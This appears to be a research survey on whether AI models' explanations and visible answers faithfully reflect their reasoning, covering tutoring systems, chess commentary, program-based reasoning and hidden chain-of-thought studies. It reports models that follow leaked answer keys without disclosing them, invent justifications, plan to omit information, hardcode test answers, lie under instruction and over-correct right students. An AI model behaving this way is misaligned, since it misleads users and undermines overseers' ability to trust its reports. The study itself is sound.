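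Suppose a student is proving by induction that a + b = b + a. Near the end, the student declares that the successor of a + d equals the successor of d + a. Lean rejects the step because the student hasn't yet used the induction hypothesis that a + d = d + a. A language model working alone might well have accepted it, since the two sides are equal.

But Lean checks a translation of the student's proof, which may not match what the student wrote. Using GPT-4o-mini, LeanTutor correctly handled only 30 percent of 146 incorrect proofs. Giving the translator an instructor's solution raised its accuracy considerably, but when it mistranslated a step in a correct proof, 51 percent of the time it had copied a step from that solution. Lean could then accept a step the student never took, and the feedback would attribute the instructor's reasoning to the student.

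Patel and colleagues also compared LeanTutor with the same language model working without Lean. Graduate students with teaching experience rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Type of feedback | Language model alone | LeanTutor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the error | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Hint or question | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Explicit next step | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Lean helped most with suggesting the next step, which is also the task for which Andes needed its solver. It did not help with explaining the error, perhaps because a compiler message shows where a proof fails but not what the student misunderstood. All 21 proofs came from the 30 percent that LeanTutor had translated correctly, so the ratings show how well the split works only when its first stage succeeds. A student using the whole system would often get feedback based on a bad translation.

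*AITEE* (Knievel, Bernhardt and Bernhardt, 2025) describes a circuit-analysis tutor that divides the work in a similar way. The tutor converts a student's drawing of a circuit into a list of components and connections, finds the lecture material on the most similar circuit, and runs a simulator to calculate voltages and currents. The language model receives all of this.

Adding the simulator to an otherwise identical system raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on first-semester problems from 0.77 to 0.85, and the 405B version's from 0.85 to 0.92. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 0.96. This comparison measures only how a separate solver affects the accuracy of worked solutions. Knievel and colleagues did not test whether students learned more.

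Some of the remaining errors arose when the language model misinterpreted correct figures from the simulator. Suppose one source drives 3 amps to the right through a resistor and another drives 1 amp to the left, for a total of 2 amps to the right. If the component list and the question define the direction of current differently, the tutor may add the two figures and get 4 amps.

AITEE's simulator, like SOPHIE's, doesn't give a method that a student could follow, so the tutor takes one from the lecture notes. As with Andes's hints, this is harmless as long as the tutor doesn't claim to have used that method to get the numbers.

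### Tutors trained by annotators who knew the answer

A checked solution can also cause problems during training. Developers often train tutors on example dialogues, and the people who wrote the teacher's lines usually had the solution. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) argue in *DICE* that this teaches models to intervene when they shouldn't. An annotator with the answer can see at once whether a half-finished step is going wrong, so a correction seems justified. The trained tutor copies the correction but may have only the student's words to judge from. The dialogues also have a teacher's reply at every turn, so the tutor never learns when to let the student continue.

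In one conversation, a student has to find the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a 400-page manuscript, including 8 percent sales tax. The student correctly answers $270. SocraticLM, a model trained on synthetic tutoring dialogues, wrongly replies that the student seems to have left out the tax. The student changes the answer to $250, then works back to $270, but the tutor says there may still be a mistake. The tutor accepts $270 only when the student gives it for the third time.

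To measure how often interventions help, Pal and colleagues simulated what a student would do next after the tutor's intervention and after a simple acknowledgement. A judge model scored the student's progress as 0, 0.5 or 1 each time. The value of an intervention is the difference between the two averages:

value = average progress after intervening − average progress after acknowledging

Nearly half of the interventions in the tutoring data had zero or negative value. Interventions from teacher-led dialogues had less value than those from isolated steps on both easier and harder problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is weaker evidence that seeing the answer was the cause, because GPT-5 chose the interventions in both sets and had the reference answer each time.

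DICE uses one model to decide how to respond to the student and another to write the reply. The first model chooses among six actions, such as correcting arithmetic, asking for a justification, or accepting the step and moving on. The second writes a reply that carries out the chosen action. If the first model chooses to accept the step, a verifier first checks the student's response against the reference answer. If the response doesn't pass, the tutor asks for a justification instead.

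The researchers tested versions of the system on sessions of three increasingly hard problems, with the same 7-billion-parameter model writing the replies:

| Version | All three problems solved | Needless intervention | Wrong final answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written directly | 21.6% | 88.0% | 7.6% |
| Separate decision, no verifier | 52.0% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Separate decision and verifier | 56.4% | 2.8% | 0% |

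Separating the decision nearly eliminated needless interventions but made the tutor accept far too many wrong answers. Adding the verifier stopped this. A small language model simulated the students, so the table doesn't measure human learning. The decision model and the verifier also both received the reference answer, so some of the improvement may come from having that answer rather than from splitting the work. DICE has not shown that a tutor without the answer can judge when to intervene.

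### Good chess moves with bad reasons

Chess is useful for studying right answers with wrong explanations because engines play far better than people and can check any recommended move. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) gave a language model information from an engine, which made its commentary much more accurate. In one published example, the commentary correctly gives the engine's evaluation that a move is good, but the language model then adds a false statement.

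*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system from October 2026 that connects the solver and the explainer more closely. Its small language model reads the internal layers of Leela, a strong chess network, so it has more information than Leela's final output. QUEEN also chooses its own moves. In positions with at least five almost equally good moves, it disagreed with Leela's choice 54 percent of the time, so its text is not an explanation of what Leela would play.

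QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake in 97.1 percent of 1,000 positions from human games, compared with 86.8 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger general model. But QUEEN scored lower on whether its text used chess concepts correctly and described the moves accurately, with 2.76 out of 5 against GPT-5.6-Sol's 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style, though Gemini 3.1 Pro also outscored QUEEN, with 3.30.

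QUEEN's training helps explain this. The model repeatedly analysed the positions after its candidate moves, and another language model merged those analyses into a new explanation for QUEEN to learn from. The researchers discarded a merged explanation if its moves were illegal or worse than the original's, but did not check the rest of the text. An explanation that recommended a strong move but described a nonexistent threat could therefore become training data.

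Neither chess paper reports how often a sound move came with a false reason. The nearest figure is for the line of play that QUEEN predicts after its move. The first move was free of serious mistakes in 97.1 percent of positions, but the whole line was free of them in only 66.6 percent, so about 31 percent of QUEEN's sound first moves came with a line that contained a serious mistake later on. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6-Sol is 29 percent, although the two models found sound moves in different sets of positions. Access to a strong engine's network helped QUEEN find more good moves but did not make its supporting analysis more reliable.

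A line of analysis can contain an error and still support a true reason for the move. If a move wins a rook, that is still a good reason to play it even if the analysis goes wrong five moves later. The prose can also be false when the line has no errors, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 31 percent.

### Withholding an answer and misrepresenting it

A tutor that knows the answer is 56 and asks the student to recalculate withholds information without misrepresenting anything. The student doesn't need the answer yet and can get it later. "Check your multiplication" would also withhold the answer, but it would mislead the student in the bacon problem, who multiplied 6 by 14 correctly. "I don't know the answer either" would also be misleading, because the tutor does know it. The reply based on matching the student's steps to the reference was true but gave away the answer.

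A simulated student improved less when its tutor was trained to withhold the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor by rewarding it for the student's later success and penalizing it if judge models found that it had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. With no penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in 89.5 percent of conversations, and the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points. With a large penalty, it gave the solution away in 5.4 percent, and the success rate rose by 21 points. Some of the larger gain may come from the student copying the answer, which is why the researchers wanted to discourage leaks.

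Tutors can tell students that they are withholding a solution. Knievel and colleagues tested four language models on five dialogues. Without teaching instructions, all four models gave complete solutions in every dialogue. With the instructions, the three larger models gave none, and they responded to students' requests for a full solution by explaining that they couldn't provide one.

A tutor that rarely leaks answers or accepts wrong ones isn't necessarily truthful. In the DICE tests, a tutor fine-tuned on human teachers' replies accepted a wrong final answer in under 1 percent of sessions, but in 90 percent of sessions it kept intervening after a correct answer. It avoided endorsing errors largely because it rarely endorsed any answer, which gives students who are right good reason to think they are wrong.

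In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) tested withholding answers from students in a university discrete mathematics course. Their proof reviewer had the instructors' correct answers but could only highlight and comment on a student's draft, so students couldn't prompt it to reveal the answers. A separate chatbot had no course material and was supposed to ask guiding questions, but it gave the answer if students kept demanding it.

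Among 148 students, those with access to both tools averaged 99.6 percent on the next two homework assignments, compared with 96.6 percent for those without. Exam scores did not differ significantly. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm, while use of the reviewer, the tool with the checked answers, made no significant difference. Less confident students used the chatbot more, so the association could partly reflect who chose it. Because the control group had neither tool, the experiment can't show whether supplying the solution separately made the feedback more accurate.

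## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning: programs, sub-questions and shared traces

Giving a tutor a checked solution makes its answers more reliable, but its text still need not follow from that solution. A model's own chain of thought has the same weakness because the model still has access to the question when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the written reasoning. Lyu describes this as a missing information bottleneck. Three designs are meant to tie the answer to the reasoning by splitting the work into stages and controlling what each stage receives.

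### A program that computes the answer

One of Lyu's examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some of them for $15 each. He buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? In its chain of thought, the model calculated that all 13 sets would sell for $195 and that the games cost $160. It then added the $5 to the $195 to get $200, and answered 0.

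The correct answer is 2, because John needed $165 and so sold 11 sets. The model may have answered 0 by assuming that he sold all 13, but that assumption appears in none of its steps, and none of its calculations gives 0.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the language model write a program instead. In the first stage, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, which it writes as comments, and adds code to answer each one. In the second, ordinary software runs the code and prints the answer. For John's Lego sets, a correct program could be as short as this:

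```
money_needed = 8 * 20 + 5
sets_sold = money_needed / 15
answer = 13 - sets_sold
```

If the model assumed that John sold everything, it would have to write that assumption into the code, for instance as `sets_sold = 13`. The program would still print 0, but a reader could see why.

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this method solved 72.3 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 63.3 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. It did better on nine of ten question sets. The exception was StrategyQA, where questions are often hard because they require recalling facts, and the method scored 63.0 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for chain of thought.

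Lyu and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, since their design guarantees part of it, but one of their tests comes close. They had Codex write the program and then state the answer without running it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21.5 percent. If the programs were about as good as before, the stated answer must have differed from what the program would have printed on roughly half the problems or more, so writing good steps was not enough to make the model's answer follow from them.

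The accuracy gain matters less now. OpenAI withdrew that version of Codex in March 2023, and newer models rarely need help with school arithmetic. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, solved 93 percent of a sample of GSM8K problems with an ordinary chain of thought. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it is still a reason to use the design.

### What running the program guarantees

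The guarantee covers only one of the links between the question and what the user finally reads:

| Link | What connects the two | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Question to code | A language model's translation | No |
| Comments to code | The same model writes both | No |
| Code to answer | Software that runs the code | Yes |
| Answer to any later prose | Whatever writes the prose | No |

Another GSM8K problem shows how the first two links can fail. Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats doughnuts. The task is to find the difference between his weights after five weeks on each diet. The answer is 6.25 + 8.75, or 15 pounds, but the model's program subtracted one figure from the other and got 2.5. The code is a faithful explanation of the wrong answer, and anyone who reads it can find the mistake, but it doesn't show why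 the model chose to subtract.

The software doesn't run the comments in the same program, so a user who reads only the comments doesn't see what was run. For example, one comment contains the question of how many weeks there are in five weeks and cites the fact that a week has seven days, but the code below it just sets the number to 5 without using that fact. Lyu and colleagues checked whether the comments and code matched on which steps depended on which, and between 1.0 and 8.9 percent of the outputs broke at least one of their rules, depending on the set of problems.

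The language model can also add facts when it translates a question into a program. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the densities of pears and water, and the program compares them. The guarantee covers the comparison but not the densities. In another case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but it supported the answer partly with the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

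*Logic-LM* (2023), which presents a similar system for logic puzzles, says its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is necessary for a correct answer but not for a faithful explanation, because even a wrong formulation explains the answer it produces. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small errors in translating a problem into a formal language can badly distort the result, and that information lost in translation can make the problem unsolvable.

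In Logic-LM's third stage, either fixed rules or a language model turns the solver's result back into ordinary language. If a language model does this, the user is again relying on free text. The model could write that John sold 11 sets because he needed $165, or it could make up a tidier explanation, and running the program would not prevent either.

### Programs that already contain the answer

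Codex wrote its program straight away, but a reasoning model may solve the problem before it writes any code. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models, which they had prompted to leave the solving to the program. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning routes between them, solving logic grids and stacking blocks.

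A judge model, which agreed well with human labels, found that 85 percent of the reasoning traces tried out or eliminated possible solutions, and 77 percent reached a complete answer. Most programs then searched for the answer again without using this work, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, about 9 percent, took some or all of the answer from the reasoning.

Suppose the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model decides in its reasoning on the order Ann, Bob, Cy. It could then write a program in any of these ways:

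- The program prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" without searching. Amonkar and colleagues found 47 programs like this, 40 of them from one model on one task.
- It fixes Ann in chair 1 and searches for the other two seats. They found 88 programs that fixed part of the answer.
- It searches every arrangement but tries Ann, Bob, Cy first, so it returns that order and not the equally valid Ann, Cy, Bob. They found 28 programs steered in this way.

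The code determines the output in every case, so the guarantee holds. But it is useless in the first case, because the code contains only the answer and the reasons for it are elsewhere. The steered program is harder to spot, because a reader can see the order of the search but not that the model chose that order to reach an answer it already had.

Checking the output doesn't catch programs that simply print the model's answer when that answer is right. When the answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that simply printed it was correct, compared with 32 percent of the 84 that searched for an answer independently. However, 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning, and the model may have misunderstood the problem in the same way both times.

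Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the share of reasoning spent on solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the data worked much better. In the scheduling and route-planning tasks, the researchers replaced names, times and places with labels such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran. The amount of reasoning spent on solving fell by 97 percent, and accuracy did not fall. Without the real values, the model couldn't work out an answer to copy into the code. This method requires a problem whose data can be separated from its structure, which would be difficult for a question about Alexander the Great.

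Coding models can take a similar shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a small model that learned to pass the tests it could see by storing the expected answers in a lookup table. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its chain of thought often contained only generic remarks about debugging. Three modified training methods made the lookup table appear more often in the reasoning, though they didn't necessarily stop the model from using one. The table was in the code whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, so a reader would learn more from the program than from the reasoning.

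### Sub-questions answered in separate contexts

Many questions don't translate well into code. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, kept everything in ordinary language and controlled what the model could see at each stage. For the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, their method works like this:

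1. The model reads the question and writes sub-questions, such as when each band formed.
2. It answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. It gives 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. If a later sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer first.
3. It reads the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses yes or no.

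The second stage is meant to keep out irrelevant influences. If the user adds "I think the answer is no", that remark isn't in the context the model uses to recall when The Shins formed.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that used the same question-and-answer format in a single context. They tested all three with the same model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Because the single-context version changes the format without separating the contexts, the experiment can distinguish the effect of the format from the effect of the separation.

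| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

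Most of the extra sensitivity to planted mistakes came from the sub-question format, since it also appeared with a single context. Resistance to the user's suggestion came from separating the contexts, since with a single context the sub-questions made the model more suggestible than an ordinary chain of thought did. Biasing the model by making A the correct option in every worked example had little effect on any of the three methods.

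Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. One reason may be that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again and still got no useful answer. The method still did slightly better than the same model with worked examples and no reasoning, which got 79.7 percent right.

The table is good evidence that separation can make an answer depend more on the written steps. It is weaker evidence on whether those steps name every cause. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the user's suggestion under any of the methods, even when the suggestion changed an answer. Separation improved the score by reducing the suggestion's influence, so there was less to disclose.

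The suggestion could still influence the answer because the first and last stages see the original question. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining its choice. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tries to address this with an instruction. In one of its examples, a woman has debugged the hardest failure in a system while a man kept asking for help with routine tasks, and the model must say who is the stronger engineer. A sub-question describes both coworkers without their genders. The final prompt includes the genders again but tells the model to rely entirely on the sub-answers. Such an instruction can be effective, but it doesn't force the answer to depend only on the sub-answers, because the model still has the information it is supposed to ignore.

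*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, from November 2026, still lists both running a symbolic program and answering sub-questions separately as ways to improve faithfulness. But the figures for sub-questions come from a single 2023 model. A current reasoning model may be less suggestible to begin with, or may answer simple sub-questions so well that using them no longer lowers accuracy.

### One trace for the answer and the explanation

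Researchers often classify explanation systems by what comes first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes models that predict and then explain, models that explain and then predict, and models that do both jointly. A model that already has its answer may invent reasons for it. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tried to avoid this with a joint design, in which the answer and the explanation come from the same trace but neither can see the other:

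trace = model(question)
answer = model(question, trace, "ANSWER")
explanation = model(question, trace, "EXPLAIN")

They trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers. In one task, a made-up set of rules determines whether to grant a mortgage. For one applicant, the trace is "1,0,0,0,1", where the first four digits are test results and the last is the verdict. On the command to answer, the model writes that the mortgage is issued. On the command to explain, it writes that the loan is more than 79 percent of the property's value, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is 34 or younger, and debt payments take up no more than 40 percent of income, so the mortgage is issued.

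Without a shared trace, the answer and the explanation gave the same verdict for 82 to 88 percent of applications, depending on the model. With a shared trace, they matched every time. The effect was larger for a more abstract set of rules with seven levels of decisions, where agreement rose from around half to at least 99.5 percent.

On that harder task, the explanations were less accurate with a trace than without one. Without a trace, at least 97 percent of them ended in the correct verdict, while the answers were little better than guesses. Those explanations described how to classify the case properly, which was not how the model had reached its answer. With a trace, the answers and explanations were each correct 72 to 88 percent of the time, and the explanations almost always had the same mistakes as the answers, as faithful explanations should.

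Agreement alone doesn't prove that the answer depended on the four tests. The last digit of the trace is the verdict, so the model could copy it into its answer and ignore the others. The explainer is also given the verdict, though not the answer. When Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped digits in one model's traces, nearly all the changes carried over to both the answers and the explanations. This is good evidence that the model copied from the trace, but they don't give separate figures for flipping the tests and flipping the verdict.

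The model also still receives the question at every stage, so it relies on the trace only because it was trained to. And some of the explanation isn't in the trace. The digit 1 records that the loan passed a threshold, but the model has to supply the threshold's value, 79 percent, from its training. These were narrow tasks with known rules, and a general assistant would have to put much more into its trace.

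### A checker that doesn't see the question

A designer can test whether an explanation is enough to produce the answer, instead of making the answer depend on it. Yang asks a model to write its reasoning as a list of operations, without any intermediate values or the final answer. A verifier then tries to carry out the operations without access to the question. It uses a language model to interpret the steps and ordinary software for operations such as arithmetic.

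Yang measured the share of a model's correct answers that the verifier could also reach. For GPT-4o-mini, that share averaged 98.1 percent across four prompt styles on GSM8K, but only 38.5 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. The HotpotQA explanations often depended on facts that the listed steps didn't supply.

Prompting styles with similar accuracy sometimes differed greatly in how often the verifier could reproduce their correct answers. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, an ordinary chain of thought and a method that plans before solving both got about 70 percent of the answers right. The verifier could reproduce 96 percent of the correct answers from the ordinary chain of thought but only 46 percent from the planning method.

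Yang treats these failures as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but the test measures whether the steps are complete enough to follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would pass, because that method does give 95. The program about Martin's breakfasts leads faithfully to 2.5, but it would fail because an explanation passes only if it leads to the correct answer. Comparing the verifier's result with the model's own answer, right or wrong, would fix the second problem but not the first.

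## Hidden reasoning, its published summary and the visible answer

Most current reasoning models already separate solving from explaining, since the user may see only the reply and not the chain of thought. Because the same model writes both, it has the question and its full chain of thought available when it writes the reply. If the reply leaves out something important from the chain of thought, the cause can't be that the model lacked access to it.

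Some companies also publish a summary of the reasoning, which a different model may write. A user could learn what influenced the answer from the reasoning, the summary or the reply.

### How often the answer leaves out a hint

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gave the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers can read all of their reasoning. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA, and the six kinds of hint each pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words that referred to the hint:

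| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, or 87.8 percent. In 36.9 percent of those, the answer mentioned it too. Both therefore mentioned it in 32.4 percent of all cases (0.878 × 0.369), the figure in the top left of the table. By this count, the reasoning left out about one hint in eight (the process–trace gap), and the answer left out almost two-thirds of the hints the reasoning had mentioned (the trace–explanation gap).

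When the reasoning didn't mention the hint, the answer mentioned it in only 48 of 1,284 cases, or 3.7 percent, even though the hint was still available to the model in the question.

A reader who saw the reasoning would find the hint mentioned 88 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a reader who saw only the answer in the same responses. These figures don't show what the models would have written if their developers had trained them to reason and reply in a single text.

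### Bare letters and invented reasons

Young also read more than 60 responses closely. The models that left out the most usually gave a single letter as their visible answer. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that A was correct because the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left. It then noted that the answer key gave C, chose C, and gave "C" as its visible answer.

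That is an omission rather than a false account, because the reply doesn't describe the reasoning at all. Multiple-choice questions invite short answers, so the same models might disclose more if a user asked for an explanation.

A few replies contained misstatements. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. But the model chose D, the hinted answer, and justified it by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in its reasoning, so the model, like REX, had built a new argument for a conclusion it had reached another way.

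Other replies were vague about the source. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash cited "the provided answer key" but didn't mention that the key supposedly came from unauthorised access. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning sometimes included a plan to leave information out of the answer. In one example, the plan was not to state that option D was false, since this might cause confusion. Young found such plans in only some cases, but they show that at least some omissions were deliberate choices in the reasoning text.

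R1 also sometimes disclosed a hint in its visible answer. On a question about press freedom, it cited the hint about unauthorised access to the answer key, while GPT-OSS-120B answered only "B". R1 still followed hints, choosing the wrong answer suggested by the professor on 328 of 498 questions, but a user could often tell why from its replies.

### Differences between models and hints

The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 93.0 percent, and none of that model's 819 answers mentioned the hint. The share was 88.3 percent for the larger of two OLMo models and 58.9 percent for the smaller, but one pair of models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

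A model can have a low rate without being open with its users if its reasoning often doesn't mention the hint, because its answers then have less to leave out. Seed-1.6-Flash had a rate of 32.6 percent, but in a companion study, Young found that its reasoning acknowledged the hint only 27 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Only the reasoning mentions it |
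|---|---|
| Claim about the model's own earlier answer | 72.2% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 62.7% |
| Information about how a grader scores answers | 56.2% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | 40.9% |
| Professor's opinion | 38.7% |

When models followed the professor, they mentioned the professor in both texts 58.8 percent of the time. They may have learned that they can acceptably cite an expert as a reason but not a leaked answer key. The visible answer was less informative about the leaked key, and a school checking whether a tutor can do algebra would care much more about the key than about the professor.

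### What a keyword search can miss

Young's keywords for the visual pattern were "pattern" and "sequence", and the metadata keywords included "source". A model could easily use such words without referring to the hint, for instance when answering a biology question about a DNA sequence. The reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens, while many answers were one letter long, so accidental matches probably inflated the figure for the reasoning more than the one for the answers. The search also missed paraphrases in both texts.

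Reasoning that mentions a hint doesn't necessarily admit the hint's influence. The judges in the companion study differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. Among reasoning texts in which a model had followed the professor, the most lenient judge accepted 97.3 percent as admissions, and the strictest, which didn't count a bare mention, accepted 53.9 percent. The two disagreed on 885 of 2,034 cases, and the stricter judge rejected all but two of those. The 87.8 percent in the main study may therefore overstate how often the reasoning admitted the hint's influence. If so, some of the admissions that appear to be lost between the reasoning and the answer were already missing from the reasoning.

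A length limit also cut off some responses, which could have removed a mention from the answer. Young estimates that this raised the 55.4 percent figure by at most about 3 points.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Chua and Evans added a Stanford professor's opinion to questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 percent, against 7 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. The Qwen and Gemini reasoning models scored 47 and 68 percent, and no non-reasoning model scored above 13. The judge counted a response only if the text indicated that the opinion had changed the answer, so repeating the opinion wasn't enough.

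The advantage was smaller for less obvious cues. In one test, a black square marked the correct option in each worked example and a possibly wrong option in the question. R1 described the square's influence 25 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the best ordinary model. When a user wrote "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost none of the models gave the user's doubt as the reason.

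For the reasoning models, the judge read the chain of thought, which a user may never see. If 59 percent of chains disclosed a cue and, as in Young's data, 36.9 percent of those disclosures reached the visible answer, a user who saw only the answer would learn about the cue 22 percent of the time. The two studies used different models and judges, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much of the advantage over 7 percent could disappear when users see only the answer.

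A reward model is software that predicts which responses people will prefer. Chua and Evans suspected that training ordinary models to score well with a reward model discourages them from mentioning cues. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, and it gave higher scores to responses that left the cue out. R1's training mostly scored whether the final answer was right, so its chain of thought was under less pressure to omit cues.

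### Why 98 percent agreement doesn't contradict this

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) seems at first to conflict with Young's results. Meta tested its coding model on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it knows. In about 98 percent of the tasks it analysed, the model's reply matched the conclusion of its reasoning. (An appendix puts the figure at about 96 percent, based on 387 tasks.)

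But in 237 of those 387 tasks, the reply was a lie by the benchmark's definition. Suppose a company instructs a model to tell customers that a faulty product is safe. The model might reason that the product is unsafe, decide to follow the instruction anyway, and tell a customer that the product is safe. The reply would match the decision the model reached in its reasoning, but it would hide the fault from the customer.

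Another of Meta's measurements is closer to what a user would learn. The model's honesty score was 55.5 out of 100 when the judge read both the reasoning and the reply, and 44.8 when it read the reply alone. The reasoning often included information the model had, even when the reply contradicted it.

These studies counted different things:

| Study | Text judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
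| Young | Reasoning and answer separately | A word that refers to the hint | 87.8% of reasoning texts, 32.8% of answers |
| Chua and Evans | Chain of thought | A description of how the cue changed the answer | 59% for R1, 7% for the ordinary model |
| Meta | Reasoning compared with reply | The reply follows the approach stated in the reasoning | About 98% |

A single response could pass two of these tests and fail the third. Suppose a model reasons, "I would have chosen A, but the professor says B, so I'll choose B," and then replies "B". Chua and Evans's judge would accept the reasoning, and Meta's judge would find that the reply matches the reasoning, but Young would count the answer as omitting the hint.

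Meta also told the model to state what it really knew and to discuss any conflicts before replying. The honesty score for the reply alone rose by about 12 points, while agreement between reasoning and reply fell slightly, to 94 percent. Meta didn't test whether the new instructions made the model worse at other tasks.

### Reasoning that gives little sign of the decision

Even a user who reads the reasoning may not learn why the model decided as it did. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. The models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

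The researchers tested whether the arguments in the reasoning explained the choice. They cut off traces from Gemma 27B just before each one revealed the decision, then had Gemini 3 Flash predict the decision from the remaining text, which averaged about 1,000 words. Gemini predicted correctly for about 97 percent of the traces that led to an honest choice but only about 53 percent of those that led to a deceptive one. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

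The traces are more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53 percent as no better than chance. Half of the sample was deceptive, so in 100 traces of each kind, Gemini would have predicted deception for 53 deceptive traces and 3 honest ones. Its predictions of deception would be right about 95 percent of the time, but its predictions of honesty would be right only about two-thirds of the time, because it would also label 47 deceptive traces honest. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning should therefore give a reader only limited reassurance.

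This is consistent with Meta's 98 percent, because Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the trace that contained the decision. The full reasoning may well match the reply while its arguments do little to explain the choice. Gemma was also an ordinary model that the researchers told to deliberate, so a model trained to reason might leave clearer signs.

Reasoning can also be hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate written examples. Young recounts that its reasoning mixed languages and was poorly readable. If a clear reply follows such reasoning, the user cannot tell from its clarity whether the two match. The same would be true of a summary, since the summariser would have to supply an order and meaning that might not be in the text.

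### Summaries that another model writes

Users of the leading commercial models can't make Young's comparison, because the companies withhold the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current guide for developers, describes the process as follows:

1. Claude reasons before it replies, and the developer pays for all of this reasoning.
2. If the developer has requested a summary, a different model writes one. The model that did the reasoning never receives it.
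3. The developer gets the summary and the reply, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Sending the encrypted copy back lets Claude use the reasoning later in the conversation, but the developer can't read it.

Many newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no summary by default. No setting returns the raw reasoning, a restriction that Anthropic says prevents misuse. As recently as 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide listed one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that returned its reasoning in full.

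OpenAI also withholds the text of the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogued the controls that AI companies document, reports that OpenAI instead provides summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts". It recommends them for debugging, because they let a developer see how Gemini broke down a task and reached its conclusion.

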